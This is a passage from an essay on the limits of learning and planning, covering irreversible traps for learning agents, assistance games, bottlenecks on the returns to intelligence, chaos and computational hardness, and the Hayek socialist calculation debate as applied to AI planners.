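If the learner could go back, a single trial would show which world it was in. It would lose at most half a unit, and its regret per step would shrink towards zero. If it can't go back, its regret over 1,000 steps is at least 250 in one of the worlds. Unlimited computation doesn't help, because the data don't contain the missing information. Requiring asymptotic optimality makes things worse. A learner that never takes the option falls short for ever in the good world, so any learner guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal must eventually take it, even in the bad world.

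Humanity as a whole is in this position whenever it faces an irreversible choice. It has one history and cannot restart it after a failed trial. The AI systems that have learned most impressively by trial and error could try again after failing, as a chess program can play another game after a loss.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured how much this advantage matters for simulated robots. They varied how much of each environment was irreversible while leaving the goal reachable by a careful route. In one task, a robot arm pushed an object around a table. As the goal moved closer to the edge, the share of runs in which the object fell irretrievably to the floor rose from 10% to 95%. No runs ended this way when agents got a fresh start after each attempt. To check that the task hadn't just become harder, Shaik and Venkataraman added a shelf just below the edge, within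 the arm's reach. The object left the table as often as before, but the arm could always get it back.

The same arithmetic applies to societies. If a civilisation runs a 1% risk of falling into a trap every century, its chance of avoiding traps for 10,000 years is 37%, and that chance keeps falling towards zero over longer periods. If it instead halves the risk each century, its chance of avoiding traps for ever is about 98%. A learner can therefore go on for ever in a dangerous world if its risks shrink fast enough.

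These results are a bigger problem for some kinds of learning than for others. Many theorems about learning assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, and in such worlds a sufficiently patient Bayesian agent becomes strongly optimal. Much of science comes close to meeting this assumption, since researchers can usually try again after a failed experiment on, for example, a new alloy. Premise 2 is therefore much more plausible for knowledge about materials than for knowledge about how a whole society would fare under arrangements it could never undo.

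### Ways to learn without being trapped

The trap example assumes that the learner knows nothing about the untried option. If the learner had reason to think the good world more likely than not, taking the option would have the higher expected reward. People usually know something about the options they haven't tried. A physicist, for example, can rule out many disasters without causing them. But *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) concludes from a similar example that a learner needs some extra assumption before it can have any meaningful guarantee, and that assumption may be wrong.

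*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when they are. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities, and it judges each action by the worst case among them. The agents chose between two slot machines, one that paid 1 with probability 0.3 and one that paid 1 with probability 0.7. In a "risky" world, the better machine also had some chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while the ordinary Bayesian agents it was compared with did. The table shows the results for agents that always took the action that currently looked best.

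| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Worst-case reasoning protected the agent from a badly wrong prior, but it sacrificed a lot of reward when the danger was rare. A regret of 39.6 equals the loss from choosing the worse machine 99 times. In the trap example, an agent that looks only at the worst case never takes the untried option, so it loses 0.5 per step in the good world, twice the unavoidable minimum. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to time.

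Simulation can offer the resets that real life lacks, but a simulated trap is only as accurate as the theory behind it. Simulation works well for driving because engineers know how cars behave. For an untried social order, that theory is in doubt. Shaik and Venkataraman could label states as irreversible because their software saves a simulated world, tries to recover from a bad position and then restores the saved version. They note that real robots can't do this.

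A learner can also limit the damage through small trials, taking only actions from which it can probably return. Deutsch's preference for piecemeal improvement applies this idea to politics. Small trials protect the learner if a small version of an action shows what the large version would do. They cannot help with choices that have no small version, such as releasing something that copies itself.

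A learner can also leave dangerous exploration to a mentor who knows the environment. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the rate at which it hands over control falls towards zero. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid in which about a fifth of the squares gave rewards and another fifth were traps that deducted 30 per step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on 6.7% of steps and collected more reward than the mentor, while Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps.

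Cohen and colleagues compare this with childhood, in which parents try to keep the world safe enough that a child may break an arm but not a neck. Nobody has guided a civilisation to technological maturity before, so humanity has no mentor who knows where the traps are. The proof also guarantees only the mentor's level of success. Mentee may do better, as it did on the grid, but a guarantee of matching present human practice is much weaker than a guarantee of reaching the ceiling. Nor does the proof rule out disaster, because Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own judgement.

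The remaining reply is to do nothing when the situation is too unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut study a learner that sees a new case in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward of at most 1 that may be arbitrarily negative. The learner knows that acting is better than abstaining in the most familiar case, and that the reward changes only gradually as cases become less familiar. They prove that a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar cases are common enough, so some caution is necessary. They also prove that if every case is far from the familiar one, no learner, however cautious, can stop its regret from growing in proportion to time, because it has no safe case to start from.

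Between these extremes, their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar cases and abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the cases into small groups and keeps acting in each group until the evidence shows that acting does harm. Over T rounds, with cases that differ in *n* respects, its regret grows roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), plus a term for the cases outside the boundary. The average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly when *n* is large, as it would be for societies, which differ in far more than 100 respects. Leaving aside constants, logarithms and the extra term, a million rounds bring the average down to 0.01 when *n* is 1, to 0.32 when *n* is 10 and only to 0.87 when *n* is 100.

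Liaw and Plaut note that their model has no true traps, since a long enough run can absorb any single loss. The model also assumes that doing nothing is safe, but a society that avoids every risky innovation is still exposed to existing threats such as pandemics and asteroids.

Recognising a trap may not be enough to avoid it. Shaik and Venkataraman gave their agents a "shield" that takes over when recovery starts to look unlikely. In a navigation task, it cut the share of trapped agents from 63% to zero when the hazard was small and from 85% to 21% when it was medium-sized, but it hardly helped when the hazard was large. A shield with perfect knowledge of which states were recoverable kept every agent out. But near the edge of the table, 95% of runs ended badly with or without perfect knowledge, because the arm couldn't reach round to stop the sliding object. Knowing about a trap helps only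 if the learner can act to avoid it, so premise 2 can hold when premise 3 fails.

### Learning what people want

AIXI receives its reward as a number, but an AI that tried to improve a society would first have to find out what the people in it want. This limits what the AI can achieve even in a world without traps.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest form of the problem, with one person and one assistant. In each round the person has a preference that the assistant can't see. The person acts, the assistant observes the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Their joint regret is the gap between their total reward and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

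Suppose a man has one of ten cravings each evening and can tell his cook about it only by putting out a knife, a spoon or a bowl. The cook can respond to each signal with only one dish, so the two must settle on the three dishes that would satisfy him on the most evenings. This is easy with ten possible dishes, but with thousands of dishes and hundreds of signals there are far too many possible menus to check.

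A good shortcut is to add one dish at a time, choosing the one that satisfies the most remaining evenings. With *k* signals, each addition closes at least 1/*k* of the gap between the current menu and the best one. After *k* additions, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the best result, which is 30% for three signals and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, for many. The shortcut therefore achieves at least 63% of the best result.

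Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the person and the assistant can reach this 63% while learning separately, with a further loss that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. If they agree on a code beforehand, the further loss grows only as the square root of T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, agreeing on a code reduces the further loss from about 3% to 0.1% per round. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in general unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether RP = NP is unknown. The limit applies to fast algorithms in the worst case, so many real assistants could do better, and a learner with AIXI's resources could check every menu.

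More computation does not help when preferences react to the learner. The guarantees above allow the man's cravings to change from one evening to the next, but only in a sequence fixed before the first meal. If an adversary can choose each craving after seeing how the earlier evenings went, regret grows in proportion to time for every learner. With three signals, the adversary needs only four cravings to force an average regret of at least a quarter of a unit per evening. Since the man and the cook choose their policies independently each evening, there is always one craving that they would get right at most half the time, and the adversary picks it. A fixed code for the three most common cravings would have succeeded on at least three evenings in four.

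Real people don't choose their preferences to defeat whoever is helping them, so this result is too pessimistic about ordinary life. But their preferences still respond to what they get. Deutsch expects people to revise their aims as they learn, and an AI that raised living standards towards the physical ceiling would change what people know and what they can have. It would therefore change the preferences it was trying to learn, and the guarantee for a fixed sequence doesn't cover that case.

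## Where more intelligence stops helping

AIXI can fall into a trap despite having unlimited computation. Real learners also have to wait for experiments, build equipment and get permission. Premise 2 therefore depends partly on how much faster a society would learn if it had far more intelligence but nothing else changed.

In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Amodei calls the benefit of adding intelligence the "marginal returns to intelligence". He says a shortage of other factors can limit this benefit, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five such factors.

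| Limiting factor | Example | Does Amodei expect it to loosen? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Yes, if test-tube methods replace some animal experiments |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Yes, as AI helps to build better instruments |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies orbiting one another soon become unpredictable | He describes no way round it |
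| Constraints from people | Laws, safety rules and habits slow down clinical trials | Yes, within ethical limits, through better-run trials for example |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

Amodei expects these factors to limit AI heavily at first, but less over time as AI finds ways around more of them. He guesses that AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He is less confident of a hundredfold speed-up, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He also thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine, because the same factors would still limit what the better AI could do.

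### Growth and the scarcest input

Economists had a version of this idea long before modern AI. In 1967 William Baumol pointed out that a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and nobody wants it played faster. As factories become more productive, wages rise for musicians too, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later applied this reasoning to AI. If an economy needs many tasks that can't easily replace one another, its growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve.

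Suppose a new medicine takes five years of thinking followed by five years of trials. If an AI does the thinking a thousand times as fast, that stage takes less than two days, but the trials still take five years, so the laboratory produces medicines only twice as fast. Speeding up the thinking another thousandfold would save less than two more days.

The general formula for two inputs, A and B, that start at 1 and matter equally is

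output = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The medicine example corresponds to σ = 0.5. The table shows how output changes when A grows and B stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Output when A grows 1,000-fold | Output when A grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
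| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | No limit |

The gain from more intelligence depends on whether σ is below 1 and on the weight of the scarce input. If the trials had taken only one of the ten years, instant thinking would have made development ten times as fast.

### Evidence from software

Software is a good place to test these models because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of code-completion tools, supervised agents and autonomous agents.

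| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, or by 140% without agents that work alone. Releases rose by only 30%. The 140% figure is the fairer comparison because, according to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, since those agents can't release software directly.

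Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At that elasticity, unlimited code would multiply the next stage's output by only 2.2, even if a 1% increase in code initially raised it by 0.9%. This calculation holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but companies can move people from writing code to reviewing it.

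Demand may also be a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four online marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, but the data don't show which. The study also provides little evidence about software that companies write for their own use.

### Automating the bottlenecks

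One reply is that AI and robots can take over the scarce tasks as well. If AI can review code, run a laboratory and build more robots, human effort no longer limits that work. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of even odds for explosive growth depends on automation this broad. The weak-link models allow for it too. In the one Demirer and colleagues use, the cap on output disappears once AI needs no human help at any stage.

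Their results partly support this reply. Code completion raised releases by about 10%, and supervised agents, which also help with later stages, raised them by a further 20%. In the model, a modest improvement close to the final product can raise output more than a large one at the beginning. The gap between coding and releases could therefore close quickly.

Robots cannot eliminate every delay. A robot can replace the nurse in a trial, but testing whether a drug prevents dementia over 20 years still takes 20 years unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts the result. Some human tasks also lose their purpose when a machine does them. An AI could cast everyone's vote in a second, but the result would no longer be the citizens' decision.

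Weak links limit how fast a society learns, but not how much it can eventually learn. They are a serious objection to the prediction that a society will reach the ceiling within a decade. They matter less over thousands of years, provided that the society survives that long and overcomes each bottleneck.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Intrinsic complexity is harder to overcome. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting point grow exponentially, so better measurements extend a forecast only a little.

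Suppose that a forecaster knows today's temperature to within 0.1 °C, that the error doubles every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless when it is wrong by 6.4 °C. Six doublings turn 0.1 into 6.4, so the forecast lasts 12 days. The general rule is

forecast horizon = 2 days × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ initial error)

Measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by about 20 days, the time it takes the error to double ten times. A millionfold improvement would add 40 days. To forecast a whole year ahead, the measurements would have to be about 10⁵³ times as precise. The random motion of molecules would limit the forecast long before that. It shifts the temperature of a cubic metre of air by roughly 4 × 10⁻¹¹ °C, and an error of that size would ruin the forecast after about 74 days.

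The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small atmospheric eddies double much faster than errors in large weather systems, so each improvement in precision extends the forecast by less than the last. A superintelligence could make better use of the available data, but it could not forecast a particular day's rain years in advance.

Many useful predictions are still possible in a chaotic system. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Someone who can keep correcting a system needs only short forecasts, just as a cyclist stays upright without predicting every wobble. It is unclear whether societies are chaotic in the strict sense, and nobody has measured how quickly errors in forecasting them double. If societies are chaotic, an AI could still estimate a policy's average effect and adjust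 the policy every year, but it could not choose among societies by comparing their detailed histories over the next thousand years.

### Predicting knowledge

Karl Popper had a different reason to doubt long-range forecasts of society, which he set out in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). It applies even if nothing in the world is chaotic:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
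2. No society can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how its own scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So no society can predict the future course of its own history.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. A mathematician who predicted a future proof in full would have to write it down, so the proof would already exist. Popper extended this reasoning to any scientific predictor, human or machine. A computer predicting its own future results has to do the same calculations that produce them, so its answer comes too late to be a prediction.

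Popper's argument rules out only forecasts that depend on the content of a future discovery, as in Deutsch's example of uranium. An engineer can predict that a program will find the trillionth digit of π by Friday without knowing the digit. Forecasters can likewise extend a trend in AI's abilities without knowing which ideas will keep it going.

The argument doesn't apply to an outside predictor. A teacher can predict that a class will work out Pythagoras' theorem by the end of the lesson because she already knows the theorem. An AI far ahead of humanity might predict human discoveries in the same way. But it would have to keep its predictions secret, because publishing them would give people the knowledge now, and the forecast that they would discover it later would be false.

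The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the public's reaction to a forecast, so that it still comes true after it is published. Suppose a city forecasts that x% of drivers will use a bridge, and (80 − 0.6x)% actually do, because a higher forecast leads more drivers to avoid it. A forecast of 50% would then come true. A forecaster can't make this kind of adjustment when predicting the content of a discovery, because announcing the content gives people the knowledge.

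An AI that helped to run a society would be part of what it was trying to predict. Its own discoveries would change that society, perhaps more than anyone else's, and it could not know them in advance. This is consistent with Premise 2, which requires only that a learner find the knowledge eventually. But it rules out a complete blueprint for the best society, because the designer would need to know today what the members will learn later. Popper's preference for piecemeal reform comes partly from this argument.

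### Problems too large to search

Even a planner with perfect data may be unable to work out the best plan. Suppose a community centre has four rooms and three clubs want them on the same evening. The choir needs rooms 1 and 2 and would gain 6 units of welfare. The theatre group needs rooms 2 and 3 and would gain 8. The judo club needs rooms 3 and 4 and would gain 6. If the centre serves the club with the largest gain first, the theatre group gets its rooms, the others get nothing, and the total is 8. Serving the choir and the judo club instead gives 12.

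With three clubs, anyone can check all eight combinations. Each extra club doubles the number of combinations. A kilogram of matter computing at the Margolus–Levitin limit and checking one combination per step would take a year to check them all for about 193 clubs.

Cleverer methods can skip most combinations, but nobody knows one that is always fast, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". The computer scientist Lance Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but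 there are far too many groups to try.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that computers can solve quickly. If P equals NP, a fast method for the clubs exists. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but the question is open, and Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle it soon.

NP-hardness also describes the worst case, and particular cases can be much easier. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is NP-hard in general. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how researchers solved it exactly for 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found the shortest route in March 2003, and within three months the researchers had proved that no route could be even 0.01% shorter. They finished proving that his was the shortest in May 2004, after using the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine. A planner could similarly have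 the best arrangement for a society, or one very close to it, long before anyone could prove it.

A near-best answer is also often easy to guarantee. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) describes a fast method from 1976 that always finds a round trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, provided no detour is shorter than the direct way. Dividing grain is even easier. When each sack a person receives adds less welfare than the one before, giving every sack to whoever gains most from it produces the highest total welfare, even with billions of people.

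Fast approximation methods can't guarantee a good result when people need whole bundles, as the clubs do. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee much more than 1/√m of the best total for m rooms, which is about 1% for 10,000 rooms. Housing, jobs and schools are partly like this, since a job in one city is worth little to someone who lives in another. Real cases are rarely as hard as the worst ones, but a planner who needs a guarantee can't rely on that.

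Claims about how slow the best methods must be need care, because many of them assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly, roughly as n log log n/√(log n). Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that refuting the hypothesis doesn't by itself refute the results derived from it. But some of those results are now known to be false, including the claim that finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes time exponential in n. That problem translates into 3-SAT with only a fixed multiple of n variables,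 so the new algorithm solves it faster. Other results have lost their support but may still be true. The proof that the clubs' problem is NP-hard never depended on the hypothesis.

The refutation changes little for a planner. For a million variables, ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, the exponent falls only from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the round-trip problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he predicts that the algorithm will never beat the 3-SAT programs engineers already use.

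AI has also found a new limit on computation. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic proved an algebraic counterpart of "P differs from NP" in November. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers grows faster than any fixed power of n. This limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but it applies only to calculations built from additions and multiplications.

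Fortnow doubts that computational hardness matters much in practice. He asks what, apart from breaking codes, people could do if P equalled NP that they can't already do by other means. A planner may find it harder to get the data than to do the computation. The clubs' problem assumes that the centre knows how much each club would gain from each set of rooms. With 100 rooms there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, so no club could list its gains from all of them. Much of what people know about their own needs is also private or hard to put into words.

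## Knowledge and preferences spread among many people

Premise 3 is that people, or an AI acting for them, could apply the knowledge behind the best society to many people with their own information and aims. Economists have argued about a version of this premise since 1920, in the socialist calculation debate.

### From Mises to Hayek

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) considered a state that owns all the means of production. Its citizens could still swap cigars for cigarettes, so consumer goods would have exchange rates. But nobody would buy or sell mines, machines or land, so these would have no prices. If the state had to choose between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine, it would have no common unit for comparing the costs of these long and complicated projects.

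The economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would start with arbitrary prices, raise the price of anything in short supply, lower the price of anything left over, and continue until supply matched demand. In the 1960s he added that a computer could now solve the equations for these prices in less than a second.

The most influential case against planners like Lange's came from Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. His argument has six steps:

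1. If one mind knew everyone's preferences and all the available resources, finding the best use of those resources would be a problem of pure logic.
2. No mind knows all this. Each person has a small part of the knowledge, and the parts are incomplete and often contradictory.
3. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty.
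4. This knowledge keeps changing, and statistics can't capture it, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in quality or location.
5. The people on the spot should therefore make the decisions.
6. They also need to know how their choices fit with everyone else's, and prices give them enough of that information.

Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a mine closes and the price of tin rises from £20 to £25 a kilo. A toy maker who can use plastic instead does so, while a cannery with no good substitute pays the higher price. Neither needs to know about the mine. Some of the tin the toy maker would have used goes to the cannery, although nobody has compared their needs.

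Prices can also solve the community centre's problem. The choir would gain 6 from rooms 1 and 2, the theatre group 8 from rooms 2 and 3, and the judo club 6 from rooms 3 and 4. If rooms 2 and 3 cost 5 each and the other two are free, the choir and the judo club each pay 5 for a gain of 6. The theatre group would have to pay 10 for a gain of 8, so it takes neither room. The clubs reach the best division, with a total gain of 12, without telling anyone how much they value the rooms. The centre could find suitable prices by starting at zero and raising the price of any room that two clubs want.

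*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites theorems from the 1970s and 1980s showing that, within a broad class of mechanisms that respect privacy, none can reach a Pareto efficient result with a smaller set of messages than competitive prices need. The theorems assume that trades have no side effects on other people and that preferences and technology are "convex", which rules out cases where people need whole bundles.

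Without that second assumption, suitable prices may not exist. Suppose three clubs share three rooms, each club needs a different pair, and each would gain 6 from meeting. Only one club can meet, so one room stays empty and its price should be zero. The other two rooms must then cost at least 6 each to keep the two losing clubs away. The winner would have to pay at least 12 for a gain of 6, so it would stay away too.

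### Computing, collecting and creating the data

People who cite Hayek against planning often run together three claims, which AI affects in different ways.

The computation claim is that nobody could solve the planning problem in time, even with all the data. Computational hardness partly supports this claim, but approximations are often good enough and computers keep improving.

The collection claim is that nobody could bring the data together. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in a simulated economy with 150 sectors. The planner started with much of the information that Hayek said it could never get. Its average loss, a score combining problems such as unmet needs and pollution, was 0.10 in the main runs, against 0.27 for the better market. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours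 the planner. It had direct access to the table of which industries supply which, while the market firms made no use of that table. In a typical run, 41% of sectors had no firm at all.

The creation claim is that some of the data doesn't exist until people act. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, take this to be Hayek's real point. They compare setting prices without a market to knowing the score of a match before anyone has played it. On this view, better technology can't help, because there is nothing to collect. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate* (2025) applies the same reasoning to generative AI. Sinclair Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes information, which AI is very good at gathering, from knowledge, which people create by acting in a particular context.

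*Crisis without Collapse* adds the argument that an AI planner's training data would go out of date if the planner replaced the market. The data would come from records of what people chose when they faced real prices and limited budgets, and people would stop making such choices without a market.

The creation claim is true of much ordinary knowledge. A woman may not know whether she would move 200 miles for a better job until someone offers her one. But she would learn just as much from a public employer's offer as from a private one, as long as she could refuse it. Scientists also create knowledge in laboratories that sell nothing. So the claim is a strong objection to a planner that replaces people's choices with predictions of them, but a weaker one to a planner that gives people real choices and learns from the results.

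Investment is harder for such a planner. An entrepreneur who puts her savings into a new product loses them if her judgement is wrong, so she has a reason to be careful. A planner could pay rival teams to develop competing products, but it would need some other way to make the teams careful with the money.

### A model in which AI favours the centre

Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have fundamentally changed the terms of Hayek's argument. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) presents a model of how it could do so. In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. All three can make efforts that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then divide the earnings by a formula that credits each with what they add to every partnership that could form. Someone who owns a café has something to fall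 back on if negotiations fail, which makes effort more worthwhile.

Two numbers determine who should own the cafés. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's value, in a partnership with headquarters over one café, that the manager could obtain alone. Leaving out a part that is the same either way, a manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to

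- λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- 1/6 + α/2 if each manager owns one.

Central ownership therefore gives the managers stronger incentives when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. It always strengthens the incentives of headquarters, so it is the better arrangement whenever this condition holds. If α is 0.2, for example, the condition holds when λ is greater than 1.6.

This holds only if the managers' knowledge can be moved. If it can't, headquarters gains nothing from owning a café it doesn't know how to run, and the managers should own the cafés, as Hayek concluded. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI undermines this conclusion by turning know-how into data that a company can copy.

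AI also lets headquarters handle more cafés at once. If headquarters can process only K of N similar cafés, a sufficient condition for central ownership is

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The table applies this to 100 cafés with α at 0.2.

| Cafés that headquarters can process | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence of all three. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software to decide when each shop should mix dough or hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%.

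Most of this evidence concerns older information technology, and concentration has other causes, such as mergers. When Anthropic let a language model run a small shop in 2025, the shop failed to make a profit, though language models have improved a great deal since. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that AI makes the knowledge transferable and work out what follows, so their economic model is not a test of whether AI can collect that knowledge.

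Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local, though they think such cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy. AI has little data on rare cases and unusual tastes. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to steer itself. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence even if a machine would do it better.

Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, argues that AI could just as well move decisions outwards. The headquarters of a café franchise knows a lot about marketing and supply chains, while much of what the cafés do is already in a manual. If AI makes headquarters' know-how transferable, a café owner may no longer need the franchise. AI could also let one person do the work of a whole department. Generative AI has spread quickly, with 40% of American adults under 65 using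 it by late 2024. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that know-how can flow outwards, but they think centralisation still prevails when the cafés depend heavily on one another.

Goldfarb also doubts that a model of headquarters and managers supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Sinclair Davidson's reason for the same doubt is that planning inside a company works because markets outside it supply the prices. Walmart can plan its deliveries because it knows what diesel and lorries cost. A planner in charge of the whole economy would have no outside market to get prices from.

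Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning but argues that it works best within a competitive order guided by prices. Some AI developers also agree with Hayek. DBx (2026), an economics blogger, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which the company Thinking Machines cites Hayek and says that central planning fails because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting, not for lack of intelligence.

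### Getting honest answers

Even when people know what they want and could easily say it, they may have a reason to lie. A planner who wants to maximize total welfare gives Ana 80 of the 100 sacks of grain and Ben the rest, because she gets more welfare from grain. If Ben claims to get four times as much welfare from it as he really does, the planner gives him 80 instead. Ana then does best by exaggerating even more. More computing power doesn't help, because the planner is already calculating correctly from false reports. The man who signalled his cravings to his cook had no reason to lie, because they both wanted him to enjoy his dinner.

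Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, calls "digital socialism" a chimera, partly for reasons like this. *Has Machine Learning Rendered Simple Rules Obsolete?* describes three barriers to rules written by machine learning, from least to most serious: data may be scarce; people change their behaviour when the rules change, so past data becomes a poor guide; and people need an incentive to report the truth. Zou adds that people game whatever a planner measures. For example, a hospital rewarded for short waiting lists can keep patients off the list.

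Payments can sometimes give people a reason to report their preferences honestly. In a Groves mechanism, named after the economist Theodore Groves, each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others. At the community centre with four rooms, the other clubs could gain 8 without the choir but gain only 6 with it, so the choir pays 2. The judo club pays 2 for the same reason. The theatre group could win only by claiming a gain of more than 12, and it would then have to pay 12 for rooms worth 8 to it. No club can do better by lying. *Crisis without Collapse* observes that attaching a cost to reports in this way reinvents prices.

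The scheme works because the centre has no secrets of its own and can keep the money. Many dealings have no such third party.

### The limit for a buyer and a seller

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that some of the gains from trade must be lost when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for a good. Their theorem applies when the two values are independent and when the ranges in which they could lie overlap, with no gaps in either range. No mechanism can then meet all four of these conditions:

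- The good changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each side does best by being honest if the other side is honest.
- Nobody expects to lose by taking part, whatever their value.
- No money comes in from outside.

In the standard case, the buyer's value *v* and the seller's value *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If *x* is the gain from a trade, *v* − *c*, then its probability density is 1 − *x* for gains between 0 and 1. With perfect trading, the average gain per pair would be

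∫₀¹ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 1/6

This average includes the pairs with nothing to gain, who don't trade.

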